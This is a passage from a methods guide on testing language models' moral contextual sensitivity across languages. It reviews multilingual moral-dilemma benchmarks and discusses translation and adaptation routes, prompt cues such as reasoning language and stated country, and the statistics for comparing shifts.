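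Both surveys can help a designer check a new sample. If the designer adds a few World Values Survey questions and the participants answer very differently from that survey's national sample, their moral judgments may be unusual too. The difference could also reflect real change in the country's views, since the survey waves used for the distance index ended in 2014.

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to four language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo, 100 times each in Arabic, Farsi, English, Spanish, Japanese, Chinese, French and Russian. Scores varied by language and model. For six of the languages, Aksoy compared the models with 100 randomly selected human responses from Atari and colleagues' data. The two GPT models were generally closest to the human responses. For example, GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly from them on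 loyalty or authority.

The models are now well out of date, but the design still offers lessons. Aksoy classed English, French, Spanish and Russian as WEIRD languages and the other four as non-WEIRD. This puts Nigerians and Mexicans on the WEIRD side and the Japanese on the other, although Japan is closer to the United States than Nigeria is on the cultural distance index. The human benchmark has a similar weakness, because Irish, Kenyan, New Zealand, Nigerian and South African participants all answered in English. A random draw of English responses therefore mixes five countries with quite different averages. The significance tests also give only one result for each model and moral concern, so a model that scored too high in Arabic and too low in Japanese could seem to match people overall.

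All four models had higher purity scores in the WEIRD languages. People tended to show the opposite pattern, endorsing purity more strongly the farther their country was from the United States. The two results use different groupings, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they don't support the idea that prompting in a language brings out its speakers' values. They also don't measure moral contextual sensitivity, because the models were given only one version of each statement.

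### Keeping the whole distribution

Many datasets reduce human answers to a majority label, the action that most people chose. This loses the information needed to measure a shift in judgments, as the example below illustrates with two invented populations.

| Population | Would break the rule for a stranger | Would break the rule for a relative | CPS | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 55% | +10 points | Changes |
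| B | 5% | 45% | +40 points | Stays the same |

Like the flip rate, a change of label doesn't reliably indicate the size of the shift. B's shift is four times as large as A's, but only A's label changes.

Labels also distort the comparison with a model. In A's base scenario, 55% of people favored keeping the rule and 45% favored breaking it, so the majority label is "keep." A model that always keeps the rule matches that label every time, even though its rate of rule-breaking is 45 points below people's. If a model instead broke the rule in 45% of its answers, it would match people's rate exactly but contradict the label in all of those answers.

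With a split this close, the label may be wrong. If the true split is 55–45, a sample of three people will have the wrong majority about 43% of the time, a sample of 33 about 28% and a sample of 200 about 7%. In *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) had only three people judge each scenario in their dataset of moral dilemmas in six languages.

A study should publish how many people chose each action, separately for every version and population. It should also keep each participant's answers with their region, age group, education and first language, so that other researchers can check whether groups within the population shift differently. In a small community, age and village together may identify someone, so the public file may need broader categories than the file the researchers keep.

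## Translating, adapting or writing the scenarios

The Hindi dilemmas given to people in Uttar Pradesh and to models can be translated, adapted or written natively. A translation stays as close to the original as possible. An adaptation also replaces details specific to one culture, such as institutions, brands and holidays. In native writing, members of the population write the dilemma themselves.

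| Route | What stays the same as in English | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The setting and every detail | Whether the language of the question changes the model's answers | People judge a story set in a foreign country |
| Adaptation | The conflict and the available actions | How the model handles comparable local cases | Language and content change together |
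| Native writing | At most the type of conflict | How the model handles conflicts that local people recognize | No dilemma has an English twin |

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) used Google Translate to translate 12,000 English dilemmas about honesty, justice and autonomy into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. They call the results "controlled linguistic variants, not culturally localized dilemmas". In their view, such dilemmas test whether a model's behavior transfers between languages, but not whether the dilemmas are morally equivalent across cultures. The same would be true of a translated Contextual MoralChoice.

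Translation suits a designer who wants the model's judgments to shift equally across languages, since that standard requires identical cases. A designer who wants the model to match local judgment has more reason to adapt dilemmas or commission new ones, because people may respond to the strangeness of a foreign setting as well as to the moral conflict.

### Translation

Faults in the English text carry over into every translation, so the English needs checking first. Agarwal and Choudhury had a second model check their 12,000 generated dilemmas, and it proposed edits to 4,055 of them, including corrected labels and clearer conflicts.

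For the translation itself, survey researchers have a procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting, documentation), which the survey methodologist Janet Harkness developed and the European Social Survey uses. Applied to moral dilemmas, it could go like this:

1. Two people independently translate the dilemmas into their native language. The designer tells them which words carry the contextual detail.
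2. The translators meet a reviewer who knows both languages and the purpose of the study. They compare the two versions line by line and agree on a wording.
3. An adjudicator settles the remaining disagreements and approves the text.
4. A few people from the population read each dilemma and explain in their own words who needs help, what they could do about it and what would be wrong with doing it. The team revises anything they misunderstand.
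5. The team records the disputed wordings and the reasons for each decision, so that other researchers can check whether a surprising result comes from the translation.

Under the International Test Commission's guidelines for translating and adapting tests, developers should first establish that what they want to measure is similar enough across the populations, and later collect pilot data on the translated items. For a moral dilemma, this would include finding out whether local people think the "rule-breaking" action breaks a rule.

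Translating a base scenario and its contextual variation separately may change other words along with the intended ones, and the CPS will include their effect. It is safer to translate the base scenario and then edit only the relevant words. Even then, the edit can change more than one detail. Someone translating "your brother" into Korean normally has to choose between an older and a younger brother, and the usual word for an older brother also depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. A variation meant to add only closeness may therefore also add seniority in Korean.

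Many teams check their translations by back-translation, in which another translator puts the text back into English for comparison with the original. This is a good way to find missing sentences and wrong names. But a skilled back-translator may repair an awkward sentence without noticing, and a stilted word-for-word translation can come back closer to the original than a natural one. Back-translation also hides distinctions that English doesn't make.

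UniMoral, the six-language dataset by Kumar and Jurgens, contains translation errors that remained after a manual check. In one scenario, a police officer must decide whether to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. The Chinese scenario uses *tángxiōng*, an older male cousin on the father's side, but the answer options use *biǎoxiōngdì*, a word for male cousins through the mother or the father's sister. Back-translation would miss this error because both words would become "cousin" in English. It would probably catch a worse error in the second option, as printed. In English, the officer withholds the arrest and investigates further, but the Chinese option mentions only the risks and leaves out the action.

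### Is UniMoral translated or native?

Later papers classify this dataset in conflicting ways. *MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a benchmark that directly translates English scenarios, while *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls it "natively available" in all six languages. The original paper shows that the dilemmas are translations and only the human judgments are native.

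Kumar and Jurgens started from 16 dilemmas in three established tests of moral reasoning, including one in which Heinz considers stealing a drug for his dying wife. A Llama model generated English dilemmas in the same style, each driven by a factor such as emotions, relationships or legality. The researchers kept 288 of these and added 200 based on Reddit posts, which another Llama model had rephrased. They then machine-translated all 488 into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

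To collect the judgments, the researchers recruited up to 113 people per language through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They staggered the starting times to reach regions where people commonly speak each language. Participants chose an action in every dilemma, and in 194 of the dilemmas they also explained the choice and rated the principles and factors behind it. Everyone completed questionnaires about their moral and cultural values. With three people per dilemma, there are 8,784 judgments across the six languages, which matches the total in the paper's appendix. The main text gives 5,256, which doesn't match its figures for each language.

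Whether scenarios are classified as translated, adapted or newly written affects what others can conclude from the data. Farid and colleagues found that models agreed with local judgments most often in English. Translation could explain this, because the models read original text in English and machine translations in the other five languages. UniMoral's native labels don't rule that out, although Farid and colleagues argued that they do. They also report an analysis in which translations largely preserved the original meaning. This is better evidence, but a translation can keep most of a text's meaning and still change a detail such as whether a cousin is on the mother's or father's side.

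UniMoral's "contextual cues" describe the person who answered, whereas a contextual variation changes the situation, so its results by cue are also easy to misread. Kumar and Jurgens gave three small models one kind of information about a participant and tested whether the models could predict the participant's chosen action, the ethical principle behind it and the factor that influenced it most. The table shows average F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, calculated from the published results for each model and language.

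| Information about the participant | Action | Principle | Main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values from a questionnaire | 57 | 33 | 27 |
| Self-description | 57 | 33 | 29 |
| Cultural values from a questionnaire | 55 | 31 | 20 |
| Examples of earlier answers | 55 | 35 | 27 |

Even the best scores for choosing between the two actions were not significantly better than chance. For the principle, only the examples of earlier answers gave a result significantly above chance. The models beat chance on the main factor, which Kumar and Jurgens think depends more on surface patterns in the text. The largest of the three models had 8 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. UniMoral has no pairs of dilemmas that differ in a single detail, so it can't provide a CPS, but it is useful as a source of dilemmas that already have some local judgments.

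### Adaptation

Lee and colleagues object to direct translation because a story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant keeps its American setting when translated into Korean or Hindi. They instead made MCLASH by adapting CLASH, an English collection of 345 long descriptions of high-stakes situations.

Lee and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-32B to draft versions in Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. They preferred it to GPT-4o, which had mostly translated directly. They instructed Qwen3-32B to replace all names with local ones and alter events that were unlikely in the culture, while preserving the values in conflict and providing a counterpart for nearly every original sentence.

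Native speakers then revised the drafts using a checklist. They considered whether the situation could happen in their culture, then checked details such as food, clothing, institutions, gestures and currency. If a draft had too many problems, they could request a new one. Finally, the researchers back-translated the texts to find names that were still American. They did not calculate agreement between reviewers because several replacements can be equally good. For example, Meta could become Naver or Kakao in a Korean scenario.

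| Language | Situations | Share of the English originals |
|---|---|---|
| English | 345 | 100% |
| Malay | 330 | 96% |
| Spanish | 319 | 92% |
| Korean | 317 | 92% |
| Hindi | 277 | 80% |
| Chinese | 264 | 77% |

The published total of 1,852 situations includes 345 English originals, so 1,507 are adaptations. Adapting every original into the other five languages would have produced 1,725. The missing 218 dropped out because they were irrelevant to the culture or the model had adapted them badly. If each language lost different situations, as few as 127 would exist in all six, and only those would allow a like-for-like comparison. The losses probably aren't random, because the situations that are hardest to adapt may well be those on which cultures differ most.

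Adaptation can also change the moral problem. In one example from the reviewers' instructions, a story about racism between Black and white people becomes one about discrimination against ethnic minorities. The values in conflict may be similar, but the history and the severity of the wrong may differ.

If a model responds differently to the adapted text, the cause could be the language or the new content. A designer can separate the two by also translating the original into Hindi and translating the adapted version into English. Suppose a model then shows these relational shifts (the numbers are invented):

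| Setting | In English | In Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| American | +10 points | +6 points |
| Indian | +14 points | +10 points |

Switching to Hindi lowers the shift by 4 points in both settings, and switching to the Indian setting raises it by 4 points in both languages. A researcher who compared only the English original with the Hindi adaptation would find a 10-point shift in each and conclude that nothing had changed.

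MCLASH avoids the need for a survey by pairing each situation with descriptions of five fictional characters who have different priorities. The model must decide whether an action is acceptable from each character's perspective, and the answer ("yes", "no" or "ambiguous") follows from the description. A good score in Hindi therefore shows that a model can apply stated values in Hindi, but not that it judges as Hindi speakers do, because no Hindi speakers gave their own moral judgments.

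The same limitation affects MET, the prompting method that Lee and colleagues tested on the dataset. The model first selects the most relevant of 37 "grounds", which include moral theories, value systems and ways of handling conflict, and then reasons from them in the user's language. Prompting alone left the average MCLASH score of one small model almost unchanged, raised another's by 0.6 points and lowered a third's by 3.8. In a further version, MET-D, the researchers also trained each model on its own reasoning texts that had led to correct answers. This raised scores by an average of 3.7 points across the three models.

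Different grounds helped in different languages. In Spanish, the largest gain (11.8 points) came from reasoning about shared commitments, which Lee and colleagues link to *familismo*, the importance of family ties in Latin cultures. This link is speculative. The ground helped a model work out what fictional characters would accept, and there could be many reasons for that besides the values of Spanish speakers.

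### Native writing

*CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) draws on Chinese sources. Its scenarios come from 833 episodes of *Observations on Morality*, a television program in which people tell moral stories from their own lives, and from 229 examples of moral failings in academic papers and newspapers such as the *People's Daily*. ChatGPT helped draft the scenes and answers, 15 university students edited and labeled them, and three experts reviewed the work. Each of the resulting 7,597 templates appears in four forms, for a total of 30,388 questions. The forms differ in whether the question takes the viewpoint of someone involved or an onlooker, and in whether the model must pick the most or the least appropriate option.

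The labels are based on five principles that the researchers drew from Confucianism and other Chinese traditions: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. An action that violates any of these principles counts as wrong, but one that breaks an ordinary rule doesn't necessarily. For example, a delivery worker who stops to save someone from drowning breaks the rule about delivering food on time but violates none of the principles. Filial piety has no direct equivalent among the ten rules behind MoralChoice, so translating that dataset into Chinese would not have produced this category.

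About half of the questions are dilemmas built much like contextual variations. The team took a basic scene, identified a rule that applied to someone in it and added a legitimate reason to break the rule. But the scoring treats that reason as a temptation. Each question has one correct option, and a model loses marks if the reason moves it towards breaking the rule, so a model with a CPS of zero could have a perfect score. To measure contextual sensitivity with this material, researchers would have to present both versions of each scene with the same options, record how often the model chose each option and collect people's answers to the same questions.

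Natively written scenarios may also express the morality of only some people within a culture. State television, major newspapers and students at Chinese universities are all Chinese sources, but a farmer in Yunnan might label some cases differently. The text isn't wholly native either, because ChatGPT helped draft it. Local sources also may not adequately cover the factor a designer cares about. Only 12% of the questions concern family morality, compared with 43% for professional ethics.

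The lack of English counterparts matters less if some scenarios are translated into English. Farid and colleagues, for example, translated CMoralEval from Chinese into English and four other languages. A new study could translate one core set from English into Hindi and another from Hindi into English. This would partly correct for the home-field disadvantage that Bennis and Medin described. If a model's shifts were smaller in Hindi on both sets, the origin of the dilemmas would be unlikely to explain the difference.

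### One dilemma in Hindi

This example is an invented variant of the medicine dilemma. In the base scenario, a stranger will die without a medicine that the American drug regulator has banned, and you could smuggle it in from Mexico. In the relational variation, the sick person is "a member of your family". The table shows what a team working in Uttar Pradesh might produce.

| Route | Base scenario | Relational variation |
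|---|---|---|
| Translation | A stranger needs the medicine; the American regulator and the Mexican border remain | A member of your *parivār* needs it |
| Adaptation | A stranger needs a medicine banned in India; you could bring it from Nepal | A member of your *parivār* needs it |
| Native writing | A hospital clerk could move a stranger up the waiting list | The patient is the son of the clerk's father's younger brother |

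Sauter and Schirmer use "your family" in the same way in their hostage dilemma. The obvious Hindi translation is *parivār*, which would be translated back into English as "family". But a Hindi reader may think of a household with grandparents, uncles and cousins, while an American reader thinks of parents, siblings and children. If so, the average family member is a more distant relative in the Hindi version, and the variation is weaker. In the hostage dilemma, a larger family could also mean more lives saved, which would strengthen the variation for a different reason.

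A specific kinship term can still be ambiguous in translation. Hindi speakers often use *bhāī* ("brother") for cousins as well, so a translator who means a brother with the same parents would have to write *sagā bhāī*.

Adapting a scenario can also change how serious the crime seems. Indians can cross the border with Nepal without a visa, so smuggling medicine from there may seem easier and less serious than smuggling it from Mexico. It would also seem less serious if local police ignored the ban. If 80% of people would then break the law for a stranger, replacing the stranger with a relative could raise that figure by at most 20 points. In a place where 30% would do it for a stranger and 80% for a relative, the increase would be 50 points. The first increase would be smaller because the law deterred few people to begin with, so it wouldn't show that family matters less there.

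The hospital version may be the most realistic of the three, but it involves a different rule and a different harm, since another patient has to wait longer. Researchers can use it to test whether a model responds to kinship as people in Uttar Pradesh do, but they would have to translate it to test whether the model responds as strongly in Hindi as in English.

### Rating the variation before testing a model

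Designers can measure these differences instead of guessing at them. Before any model sees the dilemmas, people from each population rate them on three questions, using a scale from 1 to 7:

- *Closeness:* how close would you feel to the person who needs help?
- *Severity:* how wrong is it to break this rule here?
- *Plausibility:* how easily could this situation arise where you live?

Raters should not take part in the main survey, and each should see only one version of a dilemma, for the same reason as in that survey. People have to do the ratings, because a model with poor Hindi might misjudge the words that need checking. Here are invented averages for the original and the adaptation.

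| Rating | English, stranger | English, family | Hindi, stranger | Hindi, family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Severity | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Plausibility | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The variation is weaker in Hindi, where it raises closeness by 3.0 points, compared with 4.5 in English, so even a model equally sensitive to closeness in both languages would probably shift less in Hindi. Within each language, severity is the same in both versions, as it should be, because only the relationship was supposed to change. The rule is also weaker in Hindi, so the designer should expect more rule-breaking in the Hindi base scenario. A different border or a ban that the police enforce might fix this.

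Small groups of raters give only a rough answer. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the gap of 1.5 points between the two increases has a standard error of about 0.55 with 30 raters per version and 0.30 with 100. Hindi and English speakers may also use the scale differently, which is a problem of measurement equivalence. Asking raters to rank the person against a neighbor, a cousin and their own child would make the answers depend less on how people use numbers.

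The same check works for other variations if raters judge something other than closeness, such as how distressing an emotional description is or how much harm they think breaking the rule would prevent. Before seeing the model's answers, the designer should decide how large a gap is acceptable.

Removing the gap isn't always right, though. If people in Uttar Pradesh include more distant relatives in the family, that is a real cultural difference, and rewording the Hindi until the closeness ratings match would erase it from the study. Designers should match the ratings, for example by using *sagā bhāī* in Hindi and "brother" in English, if they want to know whether a given degree of closeness has the same effect everywhere. To learn how a model treats "family" as each population understands it, they should keep *parivār* and report the ratings beside the shifts.

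## Setting the language and country cues in the prompt

A finished Hindi dilemma is only part of what the model reads. The prompt also contains instructions and answer options, and it may name a country or give the model a role. "Testing in Hindi" can therefore mean changing any of these cues:

| Cue | What the designer changes |
|---|---|
| Dilemma | The story is in Hindi (the input language) |
| Instructions | "Choose one of the two actions" is in Hindi |
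| Answer options | The actions are in Hindi, and their labels may change from A and B to क and ख |
| Written reasoning | The model reasons in Hindi before it answers (the reasoning language) |
| Stated country | The user adds "I live in India" |
| Persona | The prompt tells the model "You are a native Hindi speaker" |

If a designer changes all the cues at once and a model's relational shift drops from 10 points to 4, the cause could be a poor translation or the persona. Ordinary users who write in Hindi don't assign personas, so a drop caused by the persona wouldn't affect them. Cues can also cancel each other out, as language and setting did in the adaptation example.

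### Input language and reasoning language

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied two of these cues separately. They gave models stories in English or Chinese and told them to reason in English or Chinese, which makes four conditions. Most evaluations use only the two conditions in which the story and the reasoning are in the same language.

One set of stories contains 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they acted wrongly. The other contains 1,048 scenarios from the Chinese dataset CMoralEval, which the researchers rewrote in the style of such posts. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine of the 13 models tested could run in all four conditions. Of the other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini didn't reason in Chinese even when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama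 4 Maverick produce no separate reasoning text.

Write Y(input, reasoning) for the percentage of stories in which a model judges that the narrator acted wrongly. The effect of each language is the average change in Y when only that language changes, ignoring the direction of the change:

Input effect = ( |Y(Chinese, English) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(English, Chinese)| ) / 2

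Reasoning effect = ( |Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)| ) / 2

These are the results for the Reddit posts from Ernie 4.5, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the story's language moves the rate by 2.5 points when the model reasons in English and 2.8 points when it reasons in Chinese, for an average input effect of 2.65 points. Changing the reasoning language moves the rate by 21.2 points for English stories and 26.5 points for Chinese ones, for an average reasoning effect of 23.85 points.

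Ernie is an extreme case. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points and an average input effect of 3.5 points for the Reddit posts. For the Chinese scenarios, the averages are 6.9 and 3.3 points. On average, reasoning in Chinese made the verdicts more lenient.

The two-to-one ratio is less reliable than it looks because it differs between the two sets. Applying the formulas to each model's published rates gives an average reasoning effect of 11.3 points for the Reddit posts, compared with 7.2 for the other effect, a ratio of 1.6. For the Chinese scenarios, the averages are 6.2 and 2.0, a ratio of 3.0.

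The cause of the reasoning effect is also unclear. The instruction told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, and required all output in Chinese, so it changed the persona, the reasoning and the final explanation together. When Ernie was told to reason in English about the Chinese versions of the CMoralEval stories, it never did, yet it judged 43.6% of narrators to be wrong, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. Since its visible reasoning wasn't in English in either case, the 12-point gap probably comes from the instruction itself or from the language of the explanation.

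In a follow-up with 30 stories and three models, Li and colleagues asked for answers in Chinese but told the models to keep the moral standards they would apply in English. With this instruction, verdicts changed 12% to 33% less often, although for two of the models the reduction was a single verdict.

One of the Reddit stories shows how language can act as a country cue. A couple who lost their apartment to medical debts are staying with relatives, who ask them not to shower together. In the all-English condition, the verdict was that the hosts had imposed a needless restriction on guests under great stress. In the all-Chinese condition, the verdict was that the hosts were right, partly because shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture, although nothing in the original story indicates that the family is Chinese.

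Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in Y. For the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language flipped about as many verdicts as changing the input language, with a ratio between 0.82 and 1.15 for every model. For the Chinese scenarios, four models flipped clearly more often when the input language changed. The claim that reasoning language "dominates" therefore holds for the average verdict but not for individual cases.

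They used flips to sort the models into four types. The table's rows divide the models by the share of verdicts that differ between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, with a threshold of 21%. The columns divide them by whether the ratio of reasoning flips to input flips stays in the same band (below 0.8, 0.8 to 1.2, or above 1.2) in both sets of stories.

| | Ratio stays in the same band | Ratio changes band |
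|---|---|---|
| Fewer flips | Coherent: DeepSeek | Context-Sensitive: Claude, Grok, GLM |
| More flips | Unstable: Ernie, Qwen, Nemotron, Magistral | Volatile: GPT-OSS |

"Context-Sensitive" here describes a model whose response to language depends on the dataset, which is different from moral contextual sensitivity. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the types are rough. The threshold is the median of the nine models, and the model at the median is GPT-OSS, the only one classed as Volatile. Even DeepSeek, the "Coherent" model, changed 17% of its verdicts on the Reddit posts. Without a control such as a reworded English prompt, we can't tell how many verdicts flipped because of the Chinese and how many were close cases that any edit would have flipped.

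The study covers one language pair, so the leniency might come from Chinese in particular or from any language other than English. Its instructions control only the reasoning a model writes out, not its internal computation. The model-made translations are a smaller worry, because Li and colleagues found similar effects when they repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate and eight models (7.8 points for reasoning, 3.4 for input). However, the average drop in condemnation between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

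For moral contextual sensitivity, the main limitation is that each story had only one version, so the effects are on verdicts, not on how verdicts shift with context. Y can be any measured quantity, so a new study can use the same formulas with the CPS as Y.

### Naming a country

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated the language of the prompt from a stated country. The audit gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave aging parents for a job abroad. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

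| Condition | Prompt language | Country stated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | English | No | 4.23 |
| C2 | Local | No | 3.94 |
| C3 | Local | Yes | 3.74 |
| C4 | English | Yes | 3.71 |

C1 was the baseline and counted as the United States. The other three conditions covered nine countries, including Nigeria, where the local language was English. C1 had 30 responses and the others had 270 each, for a total of 840, and none was a refusal.

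The difference between C2 and C3 isolates the effect of the country. Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to a prompt in the local language made the advice 0.20 points more collectivist. The difference between C3 and C4 isolates the effect of the language, which averages only 0.03 points because the models moved in opposite directions. The local language lowered Claude's score by 0.14 (p = 0.017) but raised Gemini's by 0.14 (p = 0.034) and GPT-5.4's by 0.09 (p = 0.097). After a correction for three comparisons, even Claude's result is borderline. Jeripity Venkata concludes that GPT-5.4 responds only to the stated country, but its language effect is too close to Gemini's to show that the two models differ in this way.

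The audit also reports large country effects from comparing C4 with C1. These are less reliable because the scoring prompt named the user's country. The scoring models rated C1 as advice to an American and C4 as advice to an Indian or a Nigerian, so they may have applied different standards to each. Their scores also agreed only moderately (r = 0.575).

The audit's main finding is that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the values people reported in the World Values Survey. The gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and was reversed for Japan (−0.43). The benchmark is questionable. For the dilemma about arranged marriage, it was each country's attitude to divorce, rescaled so that Nigeria scored 1.00 and Japan 5.00. A national average can reach the end of a scale only if everyone gives the same extreme answer, so the rescaling probably exaggerated the differences between countries.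 The comparison of conditions doesn't depend on this benchmark and is more useful to a designer.

A country cue may also have little effect. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of most scales. A model that answers this way will appear to match any country whose people hold moderate views. Prompting in a country's own language usually improved the match.

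Asking a model to adopt a cultural persona is no more dependable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, prompted five models to answer opinion surveys as people from 15 countries would. With a simple prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimized prompt reduced this to 1.9 times, so the models' answers were still a worse guide to a population than the answers of people in another country.

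### Judging and reporting

A study has to separate questions that ask for a judgment, such as "Should I smuggle the medicine?", from questions about what other people would do, such as "Would most people in India smuggle it?" A model can answer the second question correctly and still give advice that few Indians would agree with.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models, in English, to report the moral norms of different countries. The prompt told a model to recall a country's norms about a behavior, such as divorce or cheating on taxes, and to reason about whether it is acceptable "in that culture". The model then gave a score from −1 to 1. *EvalMORAAL* averaged the scores over five samples and compared them with World Values Survey answers from 55 countries. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of 0.90. The average correlation across all the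 models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones.

A high correlation shows that a model's reports roughly follow the survey, but it is weak evidence of sensitivity. Each behavior has only one score per country, so there is no pair of versions to calculate a CPS from. The correlation also pools all the topics. A model that gave every country the same scores could still do fairly well, because people almost everywhere condemn terrorism more strongly than divorce. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) also tests reporting. It compares the probabilities that models assign to opposite endings of sentences of the form "People in [country] believe [behavior] is [judgment]".

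A designer could test sensitivity with a reporting question by asking it about both versions of a dilemma. The model would estimate what share of people in Uttar Pradesh would smuggle the medicine for a stranger and what share would for a brother. The difference between the two estimates is a predicted CPS, which the designer can compare with the survey's CPS. An accurate prediction would show that the model can describe how local judgments shift, but its own advice might shift differently.

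### Answer formats

Khan and colleagues also tested whether formatting changes that shouldn't matter affect a model's apparent values. Using 180 survey questions, they reversed the answer scale or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these edits often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A researcher who used one format in English and another in Hindi could therefore mistake a formatting effect for a cultural difference.

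In another experiment, they revisited a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model favored some countries when it had to pick a side on a four-point scale, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when they added a neutral midpoint. A forced choice can turn a negligible preference into a ranking, though a neutral option can also hide a real preference. The models in these experiments are now well out of date, so the size of the effects may have changed, but checking for them takes little effort.

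When a study measures shifts between a base scenario and a variation, a format effect cancels out if it is equally large in both. It distorts the results when it interacts with the language. Suppose a model always picks the first option in Hindi, regardless of the text. Averaging over both option orders, as the English study did, gives a rule-breaking rate of 50% in every version and a CPS of zero. The model would look insensitive to context when it had failed to answer the question. Publishing the results separately for each option order would reveal this failure.

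Refusals can have a similar effect. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 30% of its answers to the base scenario and 50% of its answers to the variation, in both languages. In English it always answers, so its CPS is 20 points. In Hindi it always refuses three of the six question forms. If each refused form scores 0.5, as in the English study, the Hindi rates become 40% and 50%, and the CPS falls to 10 points.

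Excluding refusals would restore the 20 points in this example, but only because the model refuses regardless of what it would have answered. If it refused mainly when it would otherwise have broken the rule, the remaining answers would understate rule-breaking. Li and colleagues excluded both refusals and malformed answers, and didn't count refusals by language. Each condition had between 762 and 847 valid verdicts for the 847 Reddit posts, so up to a tenth were missing. A multilingual study should calculate the CPS with and without refusals, and report refusal rates by both version and language.

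### Repeated sampling

Both Li and colleagues and Jeripity Venkata ran each prompt once at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. This measures shifts poorly because, like the flip rate, it shows only whether the more likely answer changed, not how far its probability moved. Khan and colleagues ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0 in most of their experiments, but this doesn't solve the problem because the runs mostly repeat one another. Estimating a probability requires repeated answers at a higher temperature, which should be the same in every language.

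### A minimum set of conditions

A comparison of English with Hindi needs six conditions if the model reasons in writing.

| Dilemma | Reasoning | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | None |
| Hindi | Hindi | None |
| English | Hindi | None |
| Hindi | English | None |
| English | English | India |
| Hindi | Hindi | India |

The four conditions that don't name a country separate the effect of input language from that of reasoning language. The two that name India show whether naming the country changes the shift when the language stays the same. If it does in English but not in Hindi, the model may already treat Hindi as a sign that the user is Indian. For models that answer without written reasoning, the designer can drop the two conditions in which the input and reasoning languages differ.

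The answer options and formatting instructions should be in the same language as the dilemma, as they would be for a real user. Li and colleagues used the same task instructions in every condition, so even their all-Chinese condition contained some English. To set the reasoning language, the prompt should say, for example, "Write your reasoning in Hindi," and the designer should check how often the model complies. The prompt should assign a persona only if the deployed product uses one.

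For each dilemma, the model needs to see at least the base scenario, the relational variation and a control with an irrelevant detail. With 100 dilemmas, the six question forms of the English study and ten repeats, the number of calls per model is

100 dilemmas × 3 versions × 6 forms × 10 repeats × 6 conditions = 108,000

Li and colleagues collected verdicts from nine models in four conditions with only about 68,000 calls, because they asked for one answer per story. Each additional language adds five conditions, or 90,000 calls per model, because only the English condition without a country can be reused.

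Reducing the repeats from ten to four lowers the total for English and Hindi to 43,200. Random variation in the model's answers would then give the average CPS over 100 dilemmas a standard error of at most 0.014, compared with 0.009 for ten repeats. Cutting repeats is better than dropping question forms or conditions, because extra repeats can't correct for a biased format or separate two cues that changed together.

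## Comparing shifts across languages

Once a model has answered the same scenarios in English and Hindi, every scenario has a CPS in each language. The difference in shifts subtracts one from the other:

difference in shifts = CPS(Hindi) − CPS(English)

A difference of zero means the contextual detail moved the model's answers equally in both languages, and −0.05 means it moved them 5 points less in Hindi. The average over scenarios is the figure to report. The same subtraction can also compare two human populations, or a model with a human population.

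### Why two significance tests aren't enough

Comparing shifts across languages requires testing the difference between them. If only the English shift differs significantly from zero, that doesn't show that the pattern failed to replicate in the other language. Suppose the average shift is 0.10 in English and 0.06 in Hindi, each with a standard error of 0.04. The English shift is significant (p = 0.01) and the Hindi shift isn't (p = 0.13). But the difference between them is −0.04, with a standard error of about 0.057 if the estimates are independent, so the data give no good reason to think that the languages differ (p = 0.48).

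The shortcut can also hide a real difference. If the shift is 0.05 in Hindi and 0.15 in the other language, each with a standard error of 0.02, both shifts are significant, but so is the difference between them (p < 0.001).

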